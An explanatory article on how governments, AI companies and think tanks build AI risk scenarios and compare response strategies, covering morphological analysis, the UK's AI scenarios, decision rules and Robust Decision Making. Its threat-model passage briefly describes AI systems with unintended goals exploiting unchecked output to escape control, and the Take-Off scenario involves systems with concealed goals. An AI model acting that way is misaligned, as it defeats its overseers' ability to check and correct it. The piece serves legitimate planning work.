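# How organisations evaluate their understanding of AI risk scenarios and choose responses to them

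## What it means to understand an AI risk scenario and to choose a response

An AI risk scenario is an account of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm. Governments, AI companies, research institutes and philanthropic funders write these accounts to prepare for events that have no close precedent, and they often have several that conflict. In one, AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes too fast for anyone to supervise. In another, progress slows, and most of the damage comes from people misusing systems that already exist. Organisations have to commit money and authority now, before they know which scenario will come true, because research programmes, laws and emergency teams take years to build.

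An organisation has to assess itself as well as choose responses to AI risk scenarios. It needs a way to tell whether it understands those scenarios better than it did last year, and a way to tell a well-founded response from one that succeeded by luck.

### Five terms and one example

Writers on AI risk use several overlapping terms, and the example of fast automation of AI research helps to separate them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a literature review for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of it, and the researchers checked it. The review describes how, once AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and years of progress might fit into months or weeks.

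A *scenario* describes one way the future could go. Kahn (1967) defined scenarios in *The Use of Scenarios* as "attempts to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a given situation. In the "Take-Off" scenario from the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, misaligned systems (ones whose goals differ from what their developers intended) pose severe risks, and competitors neglect safety as they race each other. Officials can plan around Take-Off without believing it will happen.

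A *forecast* attaches a probability to something that people can later check, such as a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) that AI systems carry out more than half of frontier AI research by the end of 2028. Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to come true. People still confuse scenarios with forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story about superhuman AI and aimed for predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival was as likely as not, were somewhat later.

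A *threat model* describes a particular harm and the chain of events that leads to it. For automated research, the chain might begin when a company hands most of its research to AI systems. AI capabilities then increase sharply inside the company, largely out of outsiders' sight. Staff can no longer check what the systems produce, and systems with unintended goals exploit this to escape control. Each step is a claim that people can dispute and a point where they could intervene.

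A *theory of victory* describes the steps by which the world averts the catastrophe. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, presents one as a story in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In *Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* (February 2024), Convergence Analysis, a think tank that works on existential risk from AI, observed that there was much less work on theories of victory than on threat models. It wanted such theories to be plausible, to guide action and to keep lowering the risk over time. The risk has to keep falling because even a steady 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year gives a chance of about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

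A *strategic parameter* is an uncertain feature of the world that changes which strategy is best. In the example, it is how fast capabilities grow once AI can do the research. If growth takes years, a government has time to watch, debate and legislate, but if it takes weeks, only measures already in place will help. Planners build scenarios by setting several parameters at once, so the number of possible scenarios grows quickly. Three values for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) and three for the difficulty of making AI safe give nine scenarios. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviewed, used 14 parameters, which give 15,116,544 scenarios. Planners can't avoid this problem by considering each parameter separately, because the parameters interact. For example, later AGI may look preferable,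 but sooner could be better if safety turns out to be easy.

### Signs of better understanding

Four signs suggest that an organisation's understanding has improved. Its predictions get more accurate, it knows which observations would change its mind, its people can explain and challenge the causal story, and its decisions change for reasons it can state. An organisation can show any of these signs without the others.

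Accuracy is the easiest criterion to score, but it can't be scored in time for the largest questions, such as when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who do well on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will score above 90 per cent on a given test this year, may do badly on long-term, vague ones. Forecasters can also be accurate without insight. Someone who extends a trend line may predict next year's test scores closely but have no idea what will happen when AI systems start doing the research.

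Knowing what evidence would change one's mind about a scenario is a more demanding part of understanding it. On automated research, Sarma and colleagues set out three positions. Gradualists expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect a feedback loop inside the laboratories that outsiders notice late. A third camp expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory, so that a decade or more might pass between fully automated research and superintelligence. A rise in the share of frontier research that AI systems carry out, the obvious measure to watch, is consistent with more than one of these positions, because more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace. An observer would need figures on results as well as on effort. The most informative figures are in the companies' internal productivity data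 and code logs, which an organisation may have no way of seeing even if it knows exactly what would change its mind.

A written causal story helps an organisation little if nobody on its staff could defend it. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) credits scenario work with changing managers' mental models and exposing their assumptions. It also summarises a study by Wade and colleagues of 24 large Australian companies, many of which treated climate scenarios as a formality for disclosure. Most gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or what they had assumed. Some companies leave this work to outside consultants, who presumably do much of the learning.

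Only some of those companies showed concrete shifts in investment, business model or risk management, and even a concrete shift doesn't show what caused it. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) offers a usable test: a premise is load-bearing if the decision would be different were the premise false. Suppose a company says it doubled its security budget because AI systems now run 40 per cent of its experiments. If it would also have doubled the budget at 5 per cent, the 40 per cent figure was not the reason.

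If an organisation does not state its reasons for changing course, it is hard to tell what caused the change. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team wrote three scenarios, one of which had the centre linking NASA with commercial and international partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leadership rejected the outward-looking scenarios; many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The centre later took up the linking role anyway. González and Heracleous, whose study Chermack and colleagues also summarise, credit the scenario process. They may be right, but commercial spaceflight also grew in those years, and a single case reported by a long-serving insider is not enough to distinguish the effect of that growth from the effect of the scenarios.

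### Good decisions and good outcomes

Judging a decision by how things turned out is a mistake that Jain calls outcome bias, citing a 1988 paper by Baron and Hershey. Suppose a funder ignores the automation of AI research when there is a one in five chance that it will cause trouble by 2030. The funder will look wise four times out of five, whatever its reasoning. If an agency prepares and no catastrophe follows, the preparations may have worked, or the danger may never have existed. Forecasts can also affect the outcomes used to judge them, because people act on them. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, and so may speed up that progress.

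Luck averages out for an insurer, which makes similar calls thousands of times. Nobody gets thousands of tries at the arrival of AGI. Jain therefore wants people to judge such decisions beforehand, by their explicit premises and standards of evidence. The illustration is a physics teacher who prepares to move a student on because of an 85 per cent score on drills, and then finds that the student cannot explain the physics. The whole decision rested on the premise that drill scores show understanding, and nobody had tested it. (The paper is a proposal; Jain reports no trial of the method.)

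An organisation can write down all its premises clearly and still have them wrong, so outcomes matter as tests of particular premises. If an organisation justified its spending by assuming that AI would do half of a laboratory's research by 2028, the actual share in 2028 would test that assumption, whether or not a disaster had occurred.

### Planning for one future or for many

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues against preparing only for the likeliest future with AI, although this is the simplest way to plan, takes few resources and concentrates effort. It argues that planning under deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or even the range of outcomes, has to "carry the spread", meaning that it must account for many possible outcomes. The note to *AI 2027* provides an example. An agency that planned only for the modal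 year, the single most likely one, would have prepared only for 2027, although the forecasters' own medians put more than half of the probability on later years.

The alternative is to prepare for a range of futures and adjust as evidence arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where planners work out responses to a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They sort actions by how much each depends on when transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) comes. Technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems are useful whether it comes in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if it comes soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it does not.

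When a choice depends on timing, planners decide in advance which signs should make them reconsider it. The signs Sarma and colleagues suggest include AI systems that complete multi-week software projects on their own and the automation of more than 50 per cent of AI research. Either would force planners to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) similarly tracks signals against three projections of the speed of AI progress over 36 months, and revises its assessment as the signals come in.

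Preparing for a wide range of scenarios diverts money from present problems to speculative dangers, and early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply. Sarma and colleagues also concede that the usual argument, that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much, can justify almost any precaution if taken far enough. Official procedures also hinder broad preparation. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the UK's national risk register requires a likelihood estimate, covers only a short period ahead and treats AI as a chronic pressure, which leaves little room for a sudden AI crisis. The government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers many futures, but the same paper criticises it for paying too little attention to actions.

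An organisation can assess an ordinary hazard largely by counting similar past events. Forecasters start from the frequency of such events, called the base rate, but Convergence Analysis noted that nobody can count how often humanity has survived the arrival of transformative AI. Expert judgement has not made up for the missing base rate. In a tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2023, domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on ordinary questions) debated for months without converging on the risk of extinction from AI. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years between two questions that sound alike. Definitions explain part of the spread, but Sarma and colleagues report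 that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

When probabilities are this uncertain, some analysts make a less demanding judgement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses plausibility, a qualitative judgement based on both the likelihood of a risk and the quality of the knowledge about it. A risk supported by low-quality evidence is "weakly plausible", which is a reason to seek more evidence, for example through independent assessments and incident reporting. None of the properties the paper assessed received a rating stronger than "weakly plausible".

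Gathering evidence takes time, though, and in early 2026 some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues admit that observing and then updating may be unrealistic on that schedule, because organisations would have to make the most important decisions before the evidence came in. This seems the most serious objection to adaptive planning. Sarma and colleagues respond that organisations should begin immediately with the actions they can carry out fastest, rather than wait for experts to agree.

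### Origins of scenario planning

Scenario planning came out of nuclear strategy. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, Kahn did foresight work for the US military at RAND in the 1950s, and the hypothetical wars in his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) included casualty estimates and descriptions of how ordinary people would rebuild. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the technique from thermonuclear defence projects into corporate planning from the late 1960s. Royal Dutch Shell made it famous. In the usual story, repeated in WikiEducator's *A brief history*, Pierre Wack's team of scenario planners helped Shell through the 1970s oil crisis, which many competitors failed to anticipate. Shell may well have been better prepared, but one company's success doesn't show how many others planned with scenarios and did badly.

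Scenario planning entered AI risk work piecemeal. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on it at OpenAI before *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project, and Anthropic framed its research aims around optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for the difficulty of safety. Convergence Analysis set out an early explicit programme, AI Clarity, in an April 2024 research agenda. One half of the agenda was to explore scenarios by collecting published ones, choosing key parameters and generating new combinations. The other was to evaluate strategies by collecting proposals for AI safety and governance and checking how each would perform across the scenarios. *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports ten articles and reports from the programme that year and a network of more than 30 scenario researchers, which the Centre for Future Generations joined while writing its own scenarios. Most of the output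 dealt with methods, timelines and the scenarios themselves. The fullest evaluation of strategies came in December 2024, in a comparison of cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium under different timelines and degrees of technical difficulty. By March 2025 the largest project at Convergence Analysis was the AGI Social Contract, on economic policy after AGI, and its funding was due to run out in June. Cheng, the former governance lead at Convergence Analysis, now leads the AGI Social Contract and directs research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the economic gains from AI.

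## Comparing strategies across many possible futures

To compare strategies across several futures, an analyst needs a list of the futures, a score for each strategy in each future, and a rule for choosing a strategy based on the scores. Analysts have good techniques for drawing up the list and several well-understood rules, but they often have little beyond their own judgement to base the scores on. Changing one score can affect the choice as much as changing the rule.

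### One parameter, then two

The simplest scenario set varies one strategic parameter and keeps everything else the same. Convergence Analysis reviewed an example in which the economist Korinek considers AGI in about five years, AGI in about twenty years, and business as usual. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a similar set in 2026. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), the OECD's scenarios range from a plateau to accelerated progress. The OECD gives them no probabilities and thinks current evidence cannot rule out any of them.

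Varying a single parameter can be enough to identify a useful strategy. Anthropic considers three cases that differ in how hard it is to make AI safe, and research on measuring safety is worth doing in all three. The company aims to develop both better techniques for making systems safe and better ways of measuring how safe they are. If safety is easy, the techniques help developers build beneficial systems and the measurements confirm that they are safe. In the intermediate case, the techniques may avert a catastrophe, and developers need the measurements to be sure that the risk is low. In the pessimistic case, the techniques fail, and the measurements would provide the evidence to convince everyone else of this.

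With two parameters, planners usually take two extremes of each and draw a grid with four boxes. One axis might be the speed of AI progress (slow or fast) and the other the relations between governments (cooperation or rivalry). The planner writes a story for each box and asks how a policy would fare there. Four stories are easy to remember, but anything not on the axes stays at whatever the planner assumed. This grid has no axis for whether AI systems do what their developers intend, so a planner could assume that they do in all four boxes without noticing. Adding that axis makes eight boxes, and a fourth axis makes sixteen. Convergence Analysis says that people can usually work through the combinations by hand for at most four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take.

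### Morphological analysis

Planners who want more parameters than that generally turn to morphological analysis, which *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (2017) traces to work that Fritz Zwicky, an astronomer, began in the 1930s. The analyst writes the parameters as column headings and lists the possible values under each. A scenario takes one value from every column. If the columns hold k₁, k₂, … kₙ values, the number of scenarios is

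N = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

An analyst cannot review every scenario when the number of scenarios, N, is large. But most contradictions lie between two values, so the analyst can instead check pairs of values from different parameters, a step practitioners call cross-consistency assessment. The number of pairs is the sum of kᵢ × kⱼ over every two parameters, where kᵢ is the number of values for parameter i. It grows much more slowly than N as parameters are added. Five parameters with two values each give 32 scenarios and 40 pairs, so checking pairs saves no work. Nine give 512 scenarios and 144 pairs, and ruling out a single pair removes 128 scenarios.

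*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of how human technology might develop, scored each pairing of economic, political and social conditions for consistency, from 0 (none) to 3 (high), and kept only the pairs that scored 2 or 3. This eliminated eight of the twenty pairs and left three scenarios. People assigned the scores, and a language model supplied arguments for them.

Some pairs are impossible and others merely odd, so a related technique, cross-impact balance, grades pairs instead of striking them out. The analyst scores how far each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another. This is done in both directions, since cheap solar power may encourage electric cars more than the reverse. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state that gets the most net support from the others. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and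 Decision Guidance* (2026) applies the technique to Germany's energy transition up to 2050, using a panel of five AI-simulated experts who debate the scores and attach a confidence level to each. Such a panel costs much less than a workshop, but its members probably share blind spots that five people would not.

### How UK officials built their five scenarios

The UK government's AI scenarios are an example of the whole process applied to a real policy problem. The Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts, combining workshops with morphological analysis. The team first identified five "critical uncertainties", factors that were very important and very uncertain: the capability of AI, its ownership and the constraints on it, its safety, the extent of its use, and geopolitics. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which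 gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They then tested each outcome against every other and discarded the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each.

The consistency check removed 19 combinations. Experts then voted out another eight that had passed the check, because they thought other scenarios would teach officials more. The vote was a sensible way to choose reading for busy officials, but it isn't evidence about which futures are likely.

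The June 2026 edition has six uncertainties, because labour displacement now has its own axis. Each is scored from 1 to 5 relative to what is plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The "Slow Burn" scenario, for example, scores 1 on capability, 3 on distribution and access, 4 on security, 1 on adoption, 1 on labour displacement and 3 on global cooperation. Six five-point axes allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of scores, and the edition describes five, without estimating their likelihood. AI progress slows in two of these scenarios, continues in two, and accelerates sharply in one, Take-Off. The scenarios leave out UK government intervention so that departments can test their own policies against them.

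One of several limits the officials list is that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI gets more use, although laws or habits could keep adoption low even when capability is high. The choice of scenarios is another limit, because sharp acceleration appears only in Take-Off, where the systems also have concealed goals. If a department's policy fails in that scenario, the department can't tell from the set whether the speed or the misalignment caused the failure.

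### From millions of combinations to a handful

Larger sets of scenarios force planners to leave something out of their analysis. Hua and Belfield asked whether EU competition law would still work under different paths of AI development. Their 2022 summary for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios*, covers six variables, including the speed of development and the number of developers. Convergence Analysis counted 486 combinations in the full paper, which has four variables with three values each and one with six (3⁴ × 6). Hua and Belfield took the variables almost entirely one at a time rather than assessing the law against every combination. They concluded that the law would remain strong in some scenarios and become much weaker in others. This approach could miss interactions between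 variables. For example, a regulator might cope with fast progress or with a single dominant company, but not with both together.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, kept all of their roughly 15 million combinations and used a computer to reduce them. Ten of the parameters have three values and four have four, which gives 3¹⁰ × 4⁴ combinations. (The paper reports 47 values, but these counts add up to 46.) The researchers collected ratings of every value through a survey, which received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. They removed the inconsistent pairs of values and averaged the ratings of the two values in each remaining pair. Then they grouped pairs with similar ratings by k-means clustering, which sorts items into a number of groups that the user chooses. They ended up with four scenarios, which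 they named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

Averaging the ratings is the weak step, because respondents rated each value independently and the average for a pair doesn't show whether the two are likely to occur together. A fast take-off got 45 for likelihood and an arms race got 67, which average to 56, but the probability of both happening can't exceed that of the less likely one. The ratings are also not really probabilities. For the arrival of advanced AI, respondents gave 42 to "under 20 years", 66 to "20–40 years" and 43 to "over 40 years", which add up to 151 rather than 100. The four scenarios are best read as a summary of what the respondents found likely and important in 2022. Convergence Analysis likewise warns that they predict the future only as well as expert forecasts do.

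The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, relied more openly on judgement for the scenarios it completed in 2025. It cut an initial list of 25 parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, and generated all 512 combinations of answers. Its staff then removed the combinations that contained certain pairs or triplets of answers. They ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not then treat AI as a security priority. They also set aside futures without either automated research or a reliable way of aligning very capable systems, since alignment would matter less there. Under another rule, unless a treaty coordinates development, no developer can be a year ahead of all its rivals while the American lead over China is under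 a year. Read literally, that rule also removes every treaty-free future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead.

The remaining rule excludes futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not misused on a large scale. CFG left these out because it thought futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought they were unlikely. Anyone who compared policies across the CFG scenarios would therefore find that open release went badly every time, simply because of how CFG had selected the scenarios.

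Together these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations, so most of the remaining reduction, to ten narratives, came from grouping similar futures through discussion. Another team could reasonably have reached different results. For instance, CFG treated job loss as a consequence of other parameters and left it out of its nine parameters, whereas the UK officials made it one of their axes.

### Four rules for choosing

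Suppose a government is considering three strategies for responding to the automation of AI research. It can wait and monitor, build response capacity (trained staff, legal powers and working contacts with the companies), or prepare an emergency halt that would stop large training runs within days. The table gives each strategy an invented score out of 100 in each of three scenarios. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is how many points the strategy scores below the best one for that scenario.

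| Strategy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait and monitor | 90 (0) | 50 (15) | 5 (65) |
| Build response capacity | 75 (15) | 65 (0) | 35 (35) |
| Prepare an emergency halt | 40 (50) | 55 (10) | 70 (0) |

*Expected value* weights each score by the probability of the scenario. If u(s, f) is the score of strategy s in scenario f, and p(f) is the probability of f, the rule is to choose the strategy with the highest

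EV(s) = Σ p(f) × u(s, f)

Suppose an official assigns probabilities of 0.5 to slow progress, 0.35 to continued progress and 0.15 to take-off. Building capacity then scores highest, at 0.5 × 75 + 0.35 × 65 + 0.15 × 35 = 65.5, against 63.25 for waiting and 49.75 for the halt. An official who assigns 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 should wait instead, since waiting then scores 79.75 and building capacity 71.5. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning; they reach different decisions because they disagree about how likely each future is.

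*Maximin* needs no probabilities. It looks at the worst score of each strategy and picks the strategy whose worst score is highest:

choose s to maximise min over f of u(s, f)

The worst scores are 5 for waiting, 35 for building capacity and 40 for the halt, so the halt is the maximin choice. Its worst score is only five points higher than that of building capacity, and it scores 35 points lower than building capacity if progress is slow. That 35-point difference does not affect the maximin choice, however likely slow progress is.

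*Minimax regret* asks how badly the government could miss the best available choice. The regret of strategy s in scenario f is

r(s, f) = (best score any strategy gets in f) − u(s, f)

and the rule is to pick the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 65 for waiting, 35 for building capacity and 50 for the halt, so building capacity wins. The rule has an awkward property, though. Imagine that someone adds a crash programme scoring 0, 0 and 100. Nobody would choose it, because its regret reaches 90 if progress is slow. But it raises the best score for take-off to 100, which lifts the largest regret of building capacity to 65, while the halt stays at 50. The government should now prepare the halt, although nothing about the halt, or about building capacity, has changed.

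*Satisficing* sets a bar b and counts the scenarios in which a strategy reaches it:

S(s) = number of scenarios f with u(s, f) ≥ b

The strategy that satisficing favours depends on the threshold. At 40, the halt ranks first because it passes in all three scenarios. At 50, every strategy passes in two. At 60, building capacity passes in two and the others in one each. At 80, only waiting passes in any scenario. Satisficing is therefore informative only when there is an outside reason for the threshold, such as a legal duty or a level of harm the public would not accept.

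All four rules, as written, assume that the government's choice of strategy does not affect how likely each scenario is. But an emergency halt might make take-off less likely, or it might drive research abroad. The expected-value formula would then need p(f | s), the probability of the scenario given the strategy, in place of p(f). Sarma and colleagues ask forecasters for this kind of conditional estimate, because an official who is told that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether any action would change that chance.

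### Robust Decision Making

In ordinary decision analysis, people first agree on probabilities and then rank the strategies. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) argues that on problems such as climate change this search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. Lempert and others at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), which starts with the strategies instead. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents RDM as a way to use models for something other than a best estimate of the future. Analysts take strategies that people are actually proposing and run each one through a model many times to find the conditions in which it fails.

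The procedure has five steps, and analysts often go back from a later step to an earlier one:

1. The people involved in the decision list their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties they can't control, and what they know about how actions lead to results.
2. Analysts run each strategy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. An algorithm searches the results for the simplest description of the cases in which a strategy misses its goals.
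4. The group compares the strategies, including how probable the failures would have to be before another strategy became the better choice.
5. They modify the strategies to repair the weaknesses, usually by adding actions to take only if certain signs appear, and run the tests again.

The UK officials wrote their scenarios first and left departments to test policies against them. In RDM, the important scenarios come out of step 3, so they depend on the plan being tested. Hypothetically, testing the response-capacity strategy might show that it fails mainly when automated research produces years of progress in less than six months and companies keep their internal figures secret. That combination would then become a scenario to discuss.

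Robalino and Lempert applied an early form of the method to climate policy in 2000. Their model of how businesses adopt new energy technology had thirty uncertain inputs. They selected 1,611 combinations of input values that reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but led to emissions that differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of the next century. They compared four strategies: doing nothing, a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a tax and subsidies together. The combined strategy had low regret across a wide range of futures and was also the best of the four by minimax regret.

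The payoff table shows why step 4 can end an argument about probabilities. If the odds of slow versus continued progress stay at 10 to 7, as in the first set of weights, and only the chance of take-off varies, waiting has the highest expected value while that chance is below about 8 per cent. Building capacity is best from 8 to about 41 per cent, and the halt is best above that. On these scores, two officials who put the chance of take-off at 10 and 40 per cent should both choose to build capacity.

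RAND analysts use the method for water supplies, energy and coastal protection, according to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025). Two papers from 2026 recommend it for AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that policies which depend on contested assumptions end in gridlock, when nobody can agree on the assumptions, or in overconfidence, when the plan fails because the future turned out differently. According to the paper, companies' own safety policies are good at controlling what one company releases but poor at adapting to wider shocks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which uses scenarios to work out what governments must be able to do in a crisis, proposes RDM as one way to choose among those capabilities. It would favour capabilities that are useful in many futures and cheap protection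 against the worst ones. The second criterion usefully corrects the payoff table, which treats the strategies as alternatives to choose between. For example, a government that builds response capacity can also draft the legal powers for a halt at little extra cost.

The obstacle to using RDM for AI is the model in step 2. A water agency has decades of rainfall records and a fair idea of how reservoirs behave. For AI, Sarma and colleagues report that the influential forecasting models mostly come from single teams or individuals, that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them, and that their results are very sensitive to inputs that people can estimate only to within several orders of magnitude. RDM does not require a model to predict correctly, and running it across wide ranges of inputs is a reasonable response to that sensitivity. But if the model omits a mechanism,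 such as a company hiding a dangerous result, more runs will not reveal that mechanism's effects.

### Assumption-Based Planning and signposts

Assumption-Based Planning requires no computer model. Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it in the early 1990s to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners start with a written plan and list everything that must be true for it to succeed, including unstated assumptions. They mark the load-bearing assumptions, those that would ruin the plan if they were false, and ask which of these could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. A plan for an AI response team may depend on both working telephones and what AI companies will choose to disclose, but the assumption about disclosure needs more attention because it is more likely to fail.

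For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners look for a shaping action, which makes the assumption less likely to fail, and a hedging action, which limits the damage if it does. They also choose a signpost, an observable sign that the assumption is starting to fail. The next table gives invented examples for the response-capacity strategy.

| Assumption | Shaping action | Hedging action | Signpost |
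| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There will be at least a year between AI doing most of a laboratory's research and a crisis | Require companies to give notice before they expand automated research | Draft emergency powers now | The time between major internal advances halves twice in a row |
| Companies will share their internal figures | Make disclosure a legal duty | Develop independent estimates from purchases of chips and electricity | A company delays a report or narrows what it covers |
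| The agency can hire people who understand the systems | Raise pay | Sign standby contracts with outside evaluators | Key posts stay empty for six months |

Starting from the assumptions leads planners to signs that are relevant to a decision, including some, like the empty posts, that have nothing to do with AI capabilities. Planners who start by asking what to monitor in AI tend to collect whatever is easy to measure.

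A signpost also has to appear early enough. It is useful only if

warning time ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to act

If companies report every three months, ministers need two months to decide, and recruiting and training staff takes twelve, the sign has to appear 17 months before the staff are needed. A take-off that lasts a few months can't give that much warning, so a government that takes this possibility seriously has to hire in advance and use signposts only for actions that take days. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow, and governments will need to follow several indicators in real time. Indicators also become less useful over time. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that further progress no longer shows.

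The right sign to act on depends on the kind of policy. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. They would base help for displaced workers on measured effects on jobs and wages. But retraining programmes and unemployment insurance have to be set up beforehand, since they take years of legislative and administrative work.

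Writers disagree about what should happen when a sign appears. Xavier wants stricter access controls, independent review or suspension of a system to start automatically once a predefined trigger is met. Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic trip wires, arguing that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. But that could also be because nobody had tied any action to those milestones beforehand. Assumption-Based Planning suggests a middle course. A signpost shows that a reason for the plan no longer holds, which is enough to justify an automatic review with a deadline. Automatic action makes most sense where there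 is too little warning time for a review and people can undo the action if the alarm was false.

### Probabilities by the back door

Many people who build scenarios decline to give probabilities. CFG considered it and decided not to, and the UK officials put likelihood outside their scope. Critics object that scenario sets imply probabilities anyway. When the UK team reduced 32 combinations to five, the other 27 received no weight in any test that uses the set. And if a department reports that its policy works in four of the five scenarios, it has in effect given each one, including Take-Off, a weight of 20 per cent, although nobody has argued for that figure.

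Rules that avoid probabilities are especially sensitive to which scenarios are on the list. Suppose a planner adds a fourth scenario to the payoff table, in which a later government abuses the halt powers, and scores waiting at 45, building capacity at 40 and the halt at 10. The halt's worst score falls from 40 to 10, and maximin now selects building capacity. This one addition changes the recommendation however unlikely the scenario is, because maximin ignores likelihood.

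Defenders of scenario methods reply that judging a future plausible takes less knowledge than estimating its probability, and that people who would never agree on the probability can often agree on a list of plausible futures. RDM provides a better answer by treating probability as a result of the analysis. The analysis ends with a statement such as "building capacity is best if the chance of take-off is between 8 and 41 per cent", and readers can judge whether the chance falls in that range. Analysts can also use RDM to test strategies against several sets of probabilities at once, one for each school of thought.

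This reply works when one strategy does well over a wide range of probabilities, but not when the disputed probabilities fall on either side of the point where the best strategy changes, as they would if one official put the chance of take-off at 3 per cent and another at 30 per cent. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and not in others, and that planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely. The critics are therefore right that probabilities can't be avoided altogether, though RDM shows which of them a decision depends on. The reply also doesn't help with futures missing from the list of scenarios. The CFG scenarios don't include a world with powerful open-weight models and little misuse, so no calculation over them can show how a policy would do there.

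Formal comparison shows what a set of assumptions implies, so it can reveal when people's conclusions don't follow from their own premises. Someone who accepts the scores in the payoff table and the first set of probabilities, but still wants to wait, needs to explain why. The comparison can't show that the assumptions are true, and a small change in them can change which option comes out best. Suppose response capacity is worth 15 points in a take-off instead of 35. With the first set of probabilities, its expected value drops to 62.5, just below that of waiting, which becomes the best option by that rule. The largest regret from building capacity rises to 55, so minimax regret now favours the halt. Both changes come from a single score, which depends on what officials and engineers would manage to do in the first weeks of a real emergency.

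## Experiments and crisis exercises: does working through scenarios improve judgement?

Rehearsing an emergency is one way to estimate what officials and engineers would manage to do in its first weeks. RAND, university researchers and campaign groups now stage such rehearsals for AI crises, and many more organisations have people read or write scenarios before they choose a strategy. By 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature extensively for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning improves judgement, all with students.

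### Experiments on confidence

Two of the three experiments measured confidence, with opposite results. Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast quantities related to a strategic issue they chose, such as a profit margin or a market share, and give a confidence range for each. After working with scenarios, the students widened their ranges. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology undergraduates forecast social trends fifty years ahead, including the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Those who used one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

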